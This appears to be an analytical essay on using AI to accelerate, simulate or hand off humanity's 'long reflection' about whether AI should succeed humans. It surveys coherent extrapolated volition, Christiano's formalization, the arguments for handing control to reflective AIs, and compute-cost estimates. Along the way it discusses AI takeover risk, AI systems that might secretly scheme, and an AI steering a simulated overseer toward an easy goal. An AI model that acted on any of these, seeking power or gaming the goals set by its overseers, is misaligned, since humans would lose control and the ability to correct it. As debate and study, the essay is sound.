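# Using AI to speed up or simulate a long reflection on whether humanity should be succeeded

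## The long reflection and why some want AI to shorten it

The long reflection is a proposed period in which humanity would think carefully and collectively about what is valuable before making any irreversible decision about the long-run future. Such decisions include settling other star systems, redesigning human biology and creating digital beings to replace humanity. The philosophers William MacAskill and Toby Ord brought the idea to a wider audience, MacAskill in interviews in 2018 and Ord in his 2020 book *The Precipice*. Several writers have since proposed that AI could shorten the reflection, either by helping people think faster or by doing some or all of the thinking.

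Ord puts the reflection second in a strategy of three phases, which *What is existential security*, a summary of this part of his book, lists as reaching existential security, the long reflection, and achieving our potential. An existential catastrophe, in Ord's definition, destroys humanity's long-term potential, whether through extinction, an unrecoverable collapse or an unrecoverable dystopia. Existential security means that the risk of such a catastrophe is low and stays low. Lasting safety matters because even a small risk adds up over time. At a constant risk of 1% per century, humanity would last another 100 centuries on average. If the risk started at 1% and fell by a tenth each century, Ord calculates, humanity would have a better than 90% chance of never suffering such a catastrophe. Only after reaching safety would people take their time deciding what to aim for. In a passage that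 the economist Robin Hanson quotes on his blog Overcoming Bias, Ord asks that people have enough confidence in the broad shape of the goal before each bold step that might lock in much of the future, but he doesn't require them to finish ethics first.

In early interviews collected in *Quotes about the long reflection* (MichaelA, 2020), MacAskill points to Aristotle, a gifted and committed moral thinker who still thought slavery was justified because some people's good lives depended on it. He reasons that people today are probably making equally serious mistakes, so they should value moral information and the freedom to change course. He imagines ten billion people debating for 10,000 years, with extinction risk near zero and far more intelligence and empirical knowledge than anyone has now. During that time they would not settle space or commit to a single moral method. He considers the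 delay negligible because 10,000 years is only one part in a hundred thousand of a billion-year future. He hopes the participants would converge on a shared goal, but allows that they might have to compromise and give different parts of civilization to different ideals.

No one knows how long a long reflection should take. *Long reflection*, an encyclopedia entry on the effective altruism movement's EA Forum, lists proposals from "centuries (or more)" (Ord) to perhaps a million years (MacAskill, in a different interview). According to the essay *For A Deep Reflection*, Ord has explained that he never meant the idea as an exact proposal. In Forethought's *Viatopia* (2026), MacAskill calls it one candidate for a good intermediate society, meaning a society that is on track for a near-best future without yet knowing what that future is.

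### Succession

Succession means AI systems taking humanity's place as the beings who control or populate the future. Humans might die out, or they might live on without deciding anything important. Ord discussed the possibility in the Future of Life Institute's *The Precipice* (2020), a podcast interview about his book. He would count digital beings as humanity's "rightful heirs" if they could realize one of the best futures open to us, but not if their existence had very little value. He says a catastrophic choice about succession would be another existential risk. He is content to leave the choice to later generations, as long as they make it deliberately.

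Few questions suit a long reflection better than whether humanity should be succeeded, because extinct humans can't reconsider, and humans who had ceded control to more capable systems might be unable to take it back. Succession could also happen without anyone choosing it. In *Toby Ord on the precipice and humanity’s potential futures* (Wiblin, Koehler and Harris, 2020), Ord said that humans control their own future because of cognitive abilities no other species has, and that a more intelligent AI would end that advantage. He put the chance of humanity creating such an AI this century at about 50%, and the chance of then losing control in a bad way at 20%, which makes 10% overall.

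Some people would welcome a successor if it were good enough. The podcast host Daniel Faggella interviews guests about what he calls a worthy successor, a posthuman intelligence that deserves to steer the future. His guest in The Trajectory's *If They're Conscious, We Should Step Aside*, the cosmologist Martin Rees, sees humanity as a stepping stone from Darwinian life to artificial minds that build successors of their own. On Faggella's summary, Rees thinks losing the species would be less tragic than wasting the chance to seed a more diverse and potent future. The usual reasoning is that if conscious experience gives a life its value, biology is incidental, and minds with richer experience could make a better world than ours. People who think this way often compare loyalty to the human species with older loyalties to race or nation. They add that humans ten thousand years from now may resemble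 us no more than AI systems would.

Others reject the idea outright. They argue that everything anyone knows about value comes from human lives (and perhaps animal ones), and that the abstractions offered instead go wrong when taken literally. For instance, if complexity were what mattered, the best possible universe would be random noise, by one standard mathematical definition of complexity. They also deny that people must prove themselves optimal before they may protect themselves and their descendants. Some also make an argument that should persuade even someone with no attachment to humans. They argue that evolution tested human traits over billions of years, that nobody knows which of those traits long-term flourishing depends on, and that if an AI displaced humanity and then stagnated, no one would be left to correct the mistake.

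Part of this dispute depends on unknown facts, such as whether AI systems can have experiences. Another part is about whether people are justified in favouring their own kind simply because it is theirs, and more information might never settle that. So a long reflection could end without agreement, and its designers would need to say beforehand what happens if it does.

### Why a long wait may be impossible or dangerous

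In his 2020 essay *Reflecting on the Long Reflection*, Felix Stocker argued that Ord's phases can't happen in the order Ord gives. Ending the risk of nuclear war might require a world government, or one power with a monopoly on nuclear weapons, and whether to create either is the sort of question the reflection was supposed to consider. The same is true of whether to pursue the intellectual enhancement that MacAskill hopes participants might have.

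Someone would also have to keep the peace during a long reflection. Ten thousand years is about 500 generations, and each would have to forgo gains for the sake of people more remote from them than we are from the builders of the pyramids. Anyone who expected a large prize for reaching the galaxy first would have a reason to defect. The likelier defection looked, the less everyone else would gain by waiting, which would give them more reason to defect too. Stocker concludes that only authoritarian institutions could prevent this.

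Hanson (2021) argues that many small, ordinary local choices are correlated, and that within a few decades they often add up to changes that people could reverse only at enormous cost. In his view, preventing this for centuries would take far more intrusive coordination than preventing nuclear war or pandemics, enough to be called "world government". He also doubts that the reflection would ever finish. People who grew up in a static world of value discussion would come to see it as proper, and if ending it required a strong consensus, a small group could block that forever.

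Ord had anticipated some of this. He warned that a world government could raise existential risk, through global totalitarianism or by locking in bad values, and guessed that it would be better to have only the binding international constraints needed to stop one or two countries from endangering everyone. That might keep people alive, but it doesn't answer Hanson's point about everything else that drifts in the meantime. Hanson's objection seems most damaging to MacAskill's version, which requires as little lock-in as possible, while Ord's version requires care before certain bold steps and could tolerate a fair amount of drift.

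The veto problem affects both. MacAskill writes in his later book, as quoted in Crooked Timber's *On What We Owe the Future, part 6* (2023), that if lock-in is coming either way, we should push for open-minded and morally exploratory values. A regime of permanent discussion might meet that standard and still be impossible to leave.

A long reflection would have to withstand for centuries the pressures that make restraint hard even over a few years. In 2020 Ord advised against trying to slow technology in general, since other countries might run ahead of any that held back. More recently, in conversation with Robert Wiblin, he has favoured a moratorium on superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, with location-aware chips or physical inspections to verify compliance. Wiblin's summary says a moratorium could backfire by provoking a backlash, allowing computing power to accumulate,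 or leaving many actors just below the threshold, ready to race once the ban lifts.

### How AI might shorten the wait

Most of these difficulties get worse the longer the reflection lasts. Suppose that each year carries an independent 1% chance of some actor breaking the agreement. The agreement would then have a 37% chance of lasting a century and almost no chance of lasting 10,000 years. If the reflection took only months, the agreement would not have to hold for long, a caretaker regime would have less time to become entrenched, and the people who made the sacrifice would live to learn the answer.

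Stocker calls this the best counter-argument to his own essay. He borrows estimates from the simulation argument that all humans who have ever lived performed about 10^36 mental operations in total, and that a planet-sized computer could perform 10^42 per second. On these figures, such a computer could repeat all human thought to date in a millionth of a second. If the right AI system could find the answer by computation alone, the reflection might be over in days.

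He replies that someone must first build the machine, and could set the world on a bad path while building it. He adds that a few days of computing wouldn't be a long reflection as Ord describes it, though this shouldn't trouble anyone who only wants the answer. The first reply is more serious, because a system able to do humanity's moral thinking might also be able to displace humanity.

*For A Deep Reflection* argues that once AI can automate cognitive labour, AI-assisted reflection might at some point achieve more in a few years than humans could in 1,000. A commenter on the essay replied that long chains of reasoning accumulate errors unless people test them against the world, and that this is as true in ethics as in other fields.

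MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, argue that AI could drive a century of technological progress in a few years, forcing people to make many hard-to-reverse decisions quickly, and that people can't always delegate these decisions to AI. If they are right, the changes that Hanson expects over decades could also arrive in months. A fast reflection would then make restraint easier only if moral thinking speeds up more than weapons and space technology do.

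### Acceleration, simulation and handoff

In an accelerated reflection, living people do the reflecting and AI speeds up the research, argument and communication. In 2018, MacAskill described one in which AI agents do moral philosophy, offer arguments and perhaps devise new moral experiences, while people judge what is right. Joe Carlsmith, who writes on AI alignment, takes a similar view in The Trajectory's *A Wiser, AI-Powered Civilization is the “Successor”*, treating AI as a set of tools that might help people think more clearly.

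In a simulated reflection, an AI simulates the people deliberating and reports what they would conclude. Stocker's giant computer would be an example if it ran simulated people through centuries of debate in a few days. The aim is close to extrapolated volition, which is what a person or group would want if they knew more, thought better and had reflected longer.

In a handoff, AI systems do their own reflecting and make their own decisions, without claiming to model what humans would conclude. The research organisation Forethought has published an argument for handing off to philosophically reflective AIs, on the grounds that they are more likely to get important moral questions right. In 2018, MacAskill thought it would be "reckless" to tell the AI systems running the economy to work out what is right and then do it, though he was open to transferring decisions gradually over a very long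 time.

If the verdict on succession is yes, what it means depends on how it was reached. After an accelerated reflection, it means living people made the decision, perhaps under the influence of arguments that an AI system wrote. After a simulated reflection, the verdict is a prediction of what people would have decided, and it can be wrong. Its faithfulness is how closely it matches what those people would really have concluded under the stated procedure. After a handoff, the verdict is an AI system's judgment that AI systems should inherit the future. A handoff is also a partial succession before any verdict, because AI systems already control the most important decision.

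### What a language model is

The obvious candidate for this work is a language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots. It takes in text and calculates how likely each token (a word or piece of a word) in its vocabulary is to come next. Software picks a token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the process until it has produced an essay or one side of a debate. The probabilities depend on the model's weights, a very large set of adjustable numbers.

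Developers set the weights in stages. In pretraining, an algorithm runs the model over an enormous body of text, the pretraining corpus, and repeatedly adjusts the weights to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. Formally, it minimises the average of −log p(next token | preceding tokens), which is small when the model gave the actual token a high probability and large when the model gave it a very low one. A model at this stage continues a text in the same style, whether it is a sermon or a forum quarrel, and has no settled style of its own.

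After pretraining, developers train a language model on examples of good answers, then reinforce the outputs that human raters or automated checks prefer, until it behaves as an assistant with a fairly consistent manner. Pretraining supplies a simulated reflection with the range of human voices, but later training can narrow that range toward the assistant the developers wanted.

The context window is the maximum amount of text, in tokens, that a language model can take into account at once. The model's weights normally stay fixed while people use it, so it loses whatever falls outside the window unless someone saves that text and puts it back. A window of a million tokens holds roughly 750,000 English words, or about eighty hours of continuous talk, which is very little for a century of debate. A long deliberation among language models therefore has to rely on summaries and stored notes,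 and whoever writes the summaries influences what later participants can consider.

### The steps of the task

Anyone who wanted to put the succession question to such a system would first choose between acceleration, simulation and handoff. They would then write an idealization procedure, a set of rules for whose views to start from, how to improve them, when to stop reflecting and how to resolve disagreement. They would pick a model and its training data and, for a simulation, decide how to represent particular people. Next they would run the deliberation and combine the resulting judgments into a verdict of yes, no or no agreement. They would have to check that verdict without rerunning the whole debate, probably with more AI help, and work out what authority it has. Finally, living people would ratify the verdict through a process that could also have rejected it. A choice at any of these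 steps might settle the answer early. For example, starting with only living humans could lead to the opposite verdict from starting with a group that also includes AI systems, even if every later step were identical.

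## What has been proposed, from extrapolated volition to handing over to AI

*Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, by the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky (2004), proposed building a superintelligence that predicts what humankind would want under better conditions and acts where those wishes agree. It appeared fourteen years before MacAskill's interviews on the long reflection. The proposal is a form of simulated reflection, although the AI only needs to predict the conclusion and might never work through the whole debate.

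### Coherent extrapolated volition

Yudkowsky starts with a man called Fred, who asks for box A because he thinks it has a diamond in it. The diamond is in box B. Fred has chosen box A, but in an obvious sense he wants box B, and Yudkowsky calls this second want his volition. Working it out only requires correcting one false belief. If Fred were a hunter-gatherer who had never heard of computers, it would be much harder to work out how he would want someone to program an AI. He would need years of education, and his present self might not recognise the person he became.

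The AI first models every living person's mind in as much detail as the prediction requires. It then works out what these people would want if they knew more, thought faster and better, and were more like the people they wish they were. It also predicts how they would influence one another if they had "grown up farther together". The wish to be a better person matters when people have desires they would rather not have. If Fred wants to kill Steve out of hatred, but believes that hatred never justifies killing and would be horrified at himself once the hatred faded, killing Steve is not part of his volition.

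Yudkowsky uses three rough quantities to describe how much the AI can trust a prediction. Spread is unpredictability, as when someone has a 30% chance of wanting a banana tomorrow. Muddle is self-contradiction, as when the same person would turn down a banana but complain about not having one. Distance is how hard it would be to explain the result to the person as they are now. At a short distance they would readily agree, at a medium distance they would agree only after a long education, and at a long distance they would find it incomprehensible.

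The AI then looks for coherence, meaning strong agreement among many people whose volitions have little spread or muddle and meet no strong opposition. Strength counts as well as numbers, so a firm preference held by 10% of humanity might cancel a weak and muddled one held by 60%. Ruling something out also takes less agreement than steering humanity toward a specific outcome. Suppose there is an 80% chance that our distant future selves would attach enormous value to cheesecake, for reasons we can't understand. Yudkowsky thinks this is probably a good reason to stop people from destroying cheesecakes, but may not be a good reason to fill everyone's life with them.

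Under these rules, succession would be hard to approve. Replacing humanity is a specific outcome, plenty of living people would presumably oppose it, and the best arguments for it might persuade only minds very unlike ours. A warning against succession could come from minds further from our own than approval could, and with less agreement. But Yudkowsky demoted these rules before he published the essay. He wanted the AI to be able to rewrite its own starting procedure, and he worried that if every change needed a broad compromise, the programmers' first attempt would be too hard to escape.

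The output of extrapolated volition can therefore be a new procedure. Yudkowsky hoped to ask the first version for "a piece of code that humanity wants to run", which might be a better way of extrapolating volition or something else. The programmers then wouldn't have to get everything right at once. This matters for succession because the extrapolated population could vote to count the wishes of AI systems in the next round, or even to stop counting human wishes.

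If people's wishes are too chaotic to extrapolate, Yudkowsky wants the AI to suspend itself or call a programmer, and never to guess. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a later account of the proposal, describes what to do when only some wishes agree. Nearly everyone would want to stop a machine from turning them into paperclips, so the AI should prevent that, but people might never agree on pizza toppings, so it should stay out of that choice. On succession, people might agree that no one should replace them by force and still disagree about whether humans should willingly make way. The AI would then block a forced replacement and leave the question of voluntary succession open, which in practice keeps humans in place.

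### Who counts, and who checks the result

The starting group is everyone alive now. Arbital gives three main reasons for leaving out other mammals. First, if animals deserve protection, humans who thought about it long enough would want to protect them, so adding animals directly would only matter if that judgment were wrong. Second, extrapolated animals might want things that we would regret including. Third, living people can support the project or get angry about being left out, and animals can't, so "everyone alive" is a simple line for people to agree on.

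All three reasons would also exclude today's AI systems. The third would weaken once AI systems could bargain, protest or refuse to cooperate. A project that started after that might have to include them to keep the peace, whatever anyone thought of their moral status.

A commenter on the Arbital page disputed that giving every living person equal weight is an obvious point of agreement. Someone rich might want weight to match existing influence, and someone with many children might want to count future generations. The commenter argued that if the point is to avoid a fight, each person needs enough influence to have no reason to defect, and equal weighting would take influence away from nearly every researcher, investor and regulator involved. That seems right about bargaining, but it undercuts the claim to fairness that made the scheme attractive.

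Then there is the danger that most people, even after extrapolation, would want something terrible. Arbital imagines that 90% of humanity would happily create artificial people and hurt them. Humans would stay in charge in this scenario, at the expense of the minds they made. The suggested safeguard has several stages:

1. The AI extrapolates everyone.
2. It extrapolates the people who contributed to the project, and they can accept or reject the first result but not edit it.
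3. If they reject it, the AI extrapolates everyone again, leaving out any part of a person's decision-making that would act without concern for others if it had unchecked power.
4. The contributors vote again, and if they still object, the AI shuts down.

A minority might also protect itself by bargaining. The philosopher Nick Bostrom has suggested a "parliamentary model" for disagreements between moral theories, in which each side can spend its limited influence on the decisions it cares about most. A small group of committed vegans could then protect animals from an indifferent majority. Thomas Cederborg noticed a serious flaw in one version, which is described in a 2023 addition to Arbital. If negotiation fails in this version, a lottery picks one participant to rule. Suppose 99% of participants would create a heaven worth 1 to everyone, while 1% would create a hell worth −100 to everyone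 else. The expected value of the lottery for an ordinary person is 0.99 × 1 − 0.01 × 100 = −0.01. The 99% would therefore do better to give the 1% everything they asked for in return for not creating a hell.

Yudkowsky considered adding a human check, which he called a Last Judge. This would be someone tolerant and broad-minded who looks at the predicted future and decides only whether to proceed or stop. Not looking is risky because a bug could destroy the world, but looking is also risky because even a good future will contain things that horrify people today. Arbital's example is ancient Greeks who see a future without glorious deaths in battle and reject it. This problem seems especially bad for succession, because a judge who saw a future without humans would probably stop it even if most people would have chosen it after proper reflection.

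If the first attempt fails, the programmers may try another definition of what humanity wants, but Yudkowsky allows them about three attempts. With many more, they could keep trying until they got a verdict they liked. Choosing among three results gives them log₂ 3, or about 1.6, bits of influence over the future. Arbital adds that nobody should make extrapolated volition the goal of their first advanced AI, because it is too complicated to get right so early. A project might agree on it for a second AI, after a more limited one had dealt with the immediate danger.

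### Indirect normativity and Christiano's simulated person

Coherent extrapolated volition is one kind of indirect normativity. EA Forum's *Indirect normativity* defines this as specifying an AI's values indirectly, for instance as whatever a rational agent would value under ideal conditions, and refers readers to chapter 13 of Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*. The developers tell the AI how to find the right values, and the AI has to work out what those values are.

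Bostrom also discussed what he called "half-baked" ways to do this. The blog post *Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem* concentrates on one by the AI researcher Paul Christiano. Christiano (2012), in *A formalization of indirect normativity*, wanted to specify a goal precisely, without leaving terms like "knew more" for a machine to interpret. The procedure goes roughly as follows:

1. Specify a mathematical model, H, of one person's brain.
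2. Specify a simulated environment, W, in which this person can think for centuries with a computer to help.
3. Let U be the utility function that the person eventually returns, meaning a rule that gives every possible outcome a number.
4. Have the AI choose whichever action gives the highest expected value of U.

H and W together determine U, just as the definition of pi determines its trillionth digit, so the AI can estimate U without simulating all those centuries. Its expected value calculation has to account for uncertainty about both what its actions will cause and what the simulated person would have concluded. One difficulty is that exact prediction may be impossible, and no one has a clear standard for when an approximation is good enough.

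Christiano claimed that, as far as he knew, this was the first precisely specified goal that wouldn't obviously lead to terrible consequences if an AI pursued it without restrictions. He didn't think he had solved the problem of controlling AI.

The design is much simpler than Yudkowsky's because it doesn't have to combine different people's wishes, but it relies entirely on one person's judgment. Critics object that the simulation would copy that person's biases along with their reasoning, and that centuries in such strange conditions might drive them mad or turn them into someone else. Another worry is that if the simulated person tried to take the outside AI's behaviour into account, the AI could behave in whatever way would lead them to return a goal that was easy to satisfy. One reply is that the AI has no such influence over a simulated person who ignores it. Cutting the person off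 from news of the AI would help, but they would also know less about the world they were deciding for.

The procedure's answer on succession is whatever that one person ends up believing. If they concluded that humanity should be succeeded, the AI would pursue this as its goal, and the procedure has no stage at which living people could refuse.

### Designs that keep living people in charge

The tools for an accelerated reflection would come from work that researchers often call AI for epistemics (how people form beliefs and find out what is true). People would be better informed but would still have to decide for themselves.

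In *Long Reflection Reading List*, Aldred (2024) puts Lukas Finnveden's "Project ideas: Epistemics" next to work on AI persuasion, in a section on how bad actors could corrupt a reflection from outside. A separate section on corruption from within includes essays by Wei Dai, who has long written about whether AI will be any good at philosophy. The two dangers call for different protections, because a group that kept out every propagandist could still go wrong if its own AI adviser was persuasive and bad at philosophy.

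Owen Cotton-Barratt launched an essay competition on automating wisdom and philosophy in 2024, which offered $25,000 in prizes and drew 90 entries. Aldred describes the announcement as an early-stage research agenda. The prize winners discussed several ways to build a wise AI adviser. Developers could train it to imitate people they consider wise, or reward it for answers that human raters judge wise. They could also try to work out what wisdom is and design the system around that. The least ambitious idea was to show decision-makers many wise principles and anecdotes in the hope that some would help.

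Another winning entry argued that much of wisdom consists of habits that people learn from experience and often can't explain. One of the judges, a philosopher, asked whether anyone should want an AI whose apparent insights people trust without being able to follow its reasoning. If people in an accelerated reflection accept an AI's conclusion about succession because the AI is usually right, the AI has done the reflecting, even though people still have the formal power to decide.

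Another proposal is to begin with a modest "seed" reflection, designed by a small group with AI help, and gradually grow it into a deep reflection that considers everything important about the long-run future. Its supporters use "optimal reflection" to mean whichever process would have the best expected results at working out humanity's strategy, and they leave open whether humans or AI systems do most of the thinking. Its appeal is practical, because governments could agree to a seed without first agreeing on how to run a reflection for the whole species. The proposal is still a preliminary sketch, and its conclusions are tentative.

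The sketch includes a compromise meant to win support. Everyone on Earth would be guaranteed almost any utopia they liked until the end of time, which would take only a trivial share of cosmic resources. In return, leaving the solar system (or perhaps the galaxy) would stay illegal until the reflection was over. The ban would protect distant resources from a hasty decision, but it wouldn't stop AI systems from taking over institutions on Earth in the meantime. The guarantee would also settle part of the succession question in advance. Because anyone could choose to go on living as a human forever, the reflection could no longer decide that AI systems should replace humanity completely.

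Any reflection by living people needs protection from war, manipulation and drift, and some sceptics think this requirement makes the human part unnecessary. A government would have to block the influences that make people's values worse without blocking those that improve them. To tell these apart, it would need to understand moral progress so well that it could probably calculate what the reflection would conclude.

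Someone might complain of having less influence because they hate posting on Facebook. If the government's AI corrects for this and every similar unfairness, the long reflection in effect becomes coherent extrapolated volition, with people merely carrying out the process. If it doesn't, whatever wins attention might decide the future. A government could soften this dilemma by correcting only the worst distortions, which it could do without knowing the final answer, much as courts exclude some evidence without knowing who is guilty. Still, the dilemma suggests that the conclusion is less people's own the more carefully a government supervises their reflection.

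### Handing off to reflective AIs

Handoff means deliberately giving up human control. In *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs*, the blogger Bentham's Bulldog (2026) argues that AI systems should eventually make most high-stakes decisions. Forethought published the piece as a personal guest post by a visiting scholar. It favors giving power to AI systems that do moral philosophy and change their priorities when they find good reasons, rather than to systems that merely copy current human values with the contradictions removed.

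The argument from virtue is that evolution gave humans only limited compassion and honesty, while developers can try to build AI systems with as much of either as they like. Bentham's Bulldog thinks AI models are already nicer and more reflective than people. If Claude, Anthropic's model, were coherent enough for the job, Bentham's Bulldog would generally prefer its decisions to those of most presidents. The evidence for this is thin, because good answers to questions reveal little about how a system would behave once it had power.

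The argument from competence is that a world with superintelligence will bring problems too hard for humans, such as dividing up space without wasting most of it on competition, or stopping small groups from threatening whole civilizations. The argument from speed is that some decisions may have to be made faster than any human can think. That seems a good reason to delegate emergency decisions, but it's a weak reason to delegate the decision on succession, which humans could leave open for a long time if nothing forced them to decide sooner.

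Much of the case depends on how much value we could lose by acting on a wrong moral theory. On totalism, a population's value is the sum of everyone's welfare. A critical-level theory subtracts a threshold c from each person's welfare before adding. For n people who each have welfare w, the first gives nw and the second gives n(w − c). If w is positive but less than c, a vast population is very good on the first theory and very bad on the second. Bentham's Bulldog argues that AI systems have a better chance with such questions, because philosophers have failed to settle them and most people wouldn't act on a strange answer even if they had it.

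The essay then compares three kinds of future. In the first, AI systems optimize the world for the correct values. In the second, they optimize it for a compromise among reasonable values. In the third, no one optimizes for any particular values, which is roughly what Bentham's Bulldog expects if humans stay in charge. Bentham's Bulldog guesses that each future is worth less than a tenth of the one before, so human control would achieve less than 1% of the best possible value. These guesses rely on the idea that nearly all value lies in a narrow range of futures. Someone who thinks that many different futures could be excellent would expect to gain much less from handing over to AI.

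If there are no moral facts to discover, the AI is supposed to act like a parliament of the theories that humans would adopt after ideal reflection. For example, if half of humanity would become totalists, totalists would get half the seats. In this case the handoff still depends on a simulated reflection and, like Yudkowsky's design, needs a procedure for idealizing people.

Bentham's Bulldog sets six conditions for AI systems to meet before they take over most critical decisions. The first is alignment, which requires strong evidence that they aren't secretly scheming, either from consistently good behaviour when they could get away with misbehaving or from direct study of their inner workings. The second is philosophical aptitude, which means that they want to find moral truths, will sometimes disagree with people and will change their minds. Surveys of philosophers could help to test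 this. Third, they must be willing to revise their values ("no lock-in"), and fourth, their preferences must otherwise stay stable ("coherence"). Fifth, they need enough intelligence for the decisions they make, which for most decisions means far more than any human has. Sixth, they need a record of good decisions in low-stakes roles, such as running a company, followed by a period in which humans still make the big decisions but mostly in consultation with AI.

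The conditions are sensible, but some are hard to check together. An AI that changes its values might be learning or drifting, and only someone who could recognise a good moral reason would know which. Philosophers can judge whether an AI argues well about familiar problems, but they would find it much harder to tell whether it was right about a problem they had failed to solve. Running a company well also tests foresight and honesty more than judgment about what should exist in a billion years.

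The essay is unusually open about succession, describing the best future as one with "us being disempowered in some sense", in that humans no longer make most of the important decisions. One route is to give AI systems political rights. As their numbers grew, they would come to make nearly all the decisions without any single act of handing over power, though people could still stop at specific steps, such as giving them control of the legal system. Bentham's Bulldog answers the complaint that this disenfranchises humans by saying that continued human control could disenfranchise far more digital minds. Humans might also keep control of nearby resources while AI systems use distant space for whatever is most valuable.

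Developers could prepare for this in a model's constitution, a document that sets out the values and character they want it to have. Bentham's Bulldog approves of the wording in Anthropic's constitution and wants constitutions to commit models to the true moral theory if there is one, or to a reasonable compromise among theories if there isn't.

### Where people disagree now

Some people think that even well-intentioned AI systems could accidentally corrupt human values or lead people to wrong conclusions. They would prefer to pause AI development for decades, improve human intelligence and work out how to do philosophy reliably before trusting a machine with it. Those who doubt a pause will happen propose making AI better at philosophy as a fallback. They might also use it for strategic advice, including on which questions to ask.

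Others are less worried about corruption and think that what is good for a person is roughly what that person would want on reflection. They would give everyone a share of the reachable universe, with a few restrictions, and let people trade. One person could then fill their share with artificial minds while another kept theirs human, and people would not have to agree about succession. Critics reply that ordinary people with godlike powers might remake themselves and their shares according to more or less random values. Aldred found almost no serious discussion of whether to divide the universe like this or combine everyone's preferences.

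Supporters of handoff expect an AI that matches the best human philosophers on familiar problems to do no worse than humans on unfamiliar ones. They also think an advanced AI might simulate ideal human deliberation perfectly, in which case people would lose nothing by letting it reflect for them. They disagree with supporters of a pause partly about what to compare AI with. Handoff looks better compared with decisions by today's political leaders than with a patient, well-organised human reflection. It looks worse if each leader consults a different AI and gets a different answer.

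| Design | Who reflects | Who decides | What happens to succession |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Coherent extrapolated volition | Everyone alive, as an AI predicts them | The AI, where their wishes agree; a Last Judge might stop it | Either verdict is possible, but disagreement leaves humans in place |
| Christiano's formalization | One simulated person | That person, through the goal they return | Depends on one person's conclusion, with no chance for living people to refuse |
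| AI for epistemics | Living people with AI help | Living people | Stays open until people decide |
| Optimal reflection | People and AI, in a process that grows | People collectively | Complete replacement ruled out by the guarantee to everyone alive; the rest stays open |
| Handoff | AI systems | AI systems, once they meet six conditions | AI systems control most of the future, though humans may keep nearby resources |
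| Pause | Living people, perhaps with enhanced intelligence | Living people | Postponed for decades |
| Individual shares | Each person, with AI help if they want it | Each person, within their share | Different answers in different places |

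## How much of a century of debate can be compressed

Simulation and handoff both depend on machines getting through a lot of argument quickly. The time the talking would take is fairly easy to estimate.

### The time and cost of the talking

In an illustrative case, an assembly meets six hours a day, 250 days a year, for 100 years, and one person speaks at a time at 150 words a minute. The assembly produces 54,000 words a day and 1.35 billion words in all, or about 1.8 billion tokens at three-quarters of a word per token. A language model that writes 100 tokens a second would take about 208 days to produce that much text. At $20 per million output tokens, the speeches would cost $36,000. If 100 participants each read everything once, at $4 per million tokens, the reading would add $720,000.

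These prices come from Anthropic's *Pricing* and are for Claude Opus 5.5, released in September 2026. The newer Fable 5.2 costs twice as much (Franzen, 2026, *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2*). The assumed speed is optimistic. *Claude Debuts Another Opus* gives 52.8 tokens a second for the previous model, Opus 5, and Anthropic claims that Opus 5.5 is more than 30% faster (Digital Trends, *Anthropic launches Claude Opus 5.5 with Fable 5.1 level performance*), which suggests about 69 tokens a second. Anthropic also warns that its recent models may split the same text into up to 35% more tokens.

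| | Illustrative figures | Opus 5.5, with 35% more tokens |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Length of the debate | 1.8 billion tokens | 2.43 billion tokens |
| Writing speed | 100 tokens a second | about 69 tokens a second |
| Time | 208 days | about 410 days |
| Speeches | $36,000 | $48,600 |
| Reading by 100 participants | $720,000 | $972,000 |

Anthropic sells a fast mode, at double the price, that runs Opus 5 at about 2.5 times the standard speed. A similar gain on Opus 5.5 would cut 410 days to 164. But Opus 5.5 always reasons privately before it answers, as Help Net Security's *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts costs and adds safeguards for autonomous AI* (2026) explains, and providers also bill for this reasoning. If the model wrote two tokens of reasoning for every token of speech, the speeches would take three times as long and cost three times as much.

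Reading could be much cheaper if the provider saves a model's processed copy of a text and reuses it. Franzen lists this cached reading at $0.20 per million tokens on Opus 5.5. If all 100 participants were copies of one model and read the same text before the saved copy expired, the original $720,000 would fall to about $45,000. However, in a debate the model also has to reread the earlier discussion before each new speech. If speeches averaged 1,000 tokens and each speaker reread the last 500,000 tokens, there would be 1.8 million speeches, and the rereading would cost $180,000 with caching or $3.6 million without it. The speakers would know anything older only from summaries, which lose content.

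Even a few million dollars is very little to spend on a decision about humanity's future, so time is the tighter limit. A model that completes the debate in 208 days is about 175 times faster than the assembly. It produces words 30 times faster, and running around the clock speeds it up by another factor of almost 6. At that rate, the 10,000 years of debate that MacAskill imagined would take 57 years.

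### Why more copies don't shorten a chain of argument

Developers could run thousands of copies of the model at once, each examining a different objection or starting from a different moral theory. Together they would consider far more arguments than one copy could in the same time. But extra copies don't help when each step of an argument depends on the result of the last. For example, a group can't work out how to compare the welfare of humans and AI systems until it has some idea of what welfare is, and it can't judge a tradeoff between the two populations until it can make that comparison.

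Amdahl's law, a standard result in computing, describes the limit on how much running more copies of an AI can shorten the debate. If a fraction s of the work has to happen in order and n copies share the rest evenly, the time falls to s + (1 − s)/n of what one copy would need. If a tenth of the debate has to happen in order, a thousand copies would cut 208 days to 21, and a million copies would shorten it by less than five more hours.

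Copies can partly get around this by guessing. If a step has three possible answers, three groups can each assume one and carry on. But ten such steps in a row would need 3^10, or 59,049, separate lines of argument. The method also only works if someone can list the possible answers in advance, and in philosophy the important step is often to come up with an answer that no one had thought of.

The same limit applies to Stocker's planet-sized computer. He compared its speed with the total number of mental operations in human history, most of which happened in parallel in billions of separate heads. The comparison shows how much thinking the computer could do, but we would also need to know how quickly it could finish the longest chain.

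### The argument that philosophy can go fast

In *Can AI do philosophy?*, Bentham's Bulldog argues that philosophy should move faster than most fields once AI is advanced, because people can do most of it by thinking alone. For example, Newcomb's problem asks whether to take one box or two when a reliable predictor has already filled them according to what it expects you to do. Philosophers disagree about the answer, but they don't need experiments to find it. In biology or engineering, a million brilliant AI systems might still have to wait for cells to grow or for someone to build a machine.

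The argument is about the speed of any progress AI makes. Bentham's Bulldog accepts that it doesn't show AI would be good at philosophy, and gives about 60% odds that the world could, in principle, build AI systems that discover the right answers to important moral questions.

People could debate some parts of the succession question without gathering new evidence. These include whether it is ever right to favour our own kind, and whether a huge population of slightly happy beings is better than a small one of very happy beings. A fast debate could also find contradictions in each side's position and work out what would follow if AI systems were conscious or if they weren't, but someone would still have to find out whether they are.

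### What may need calendar time

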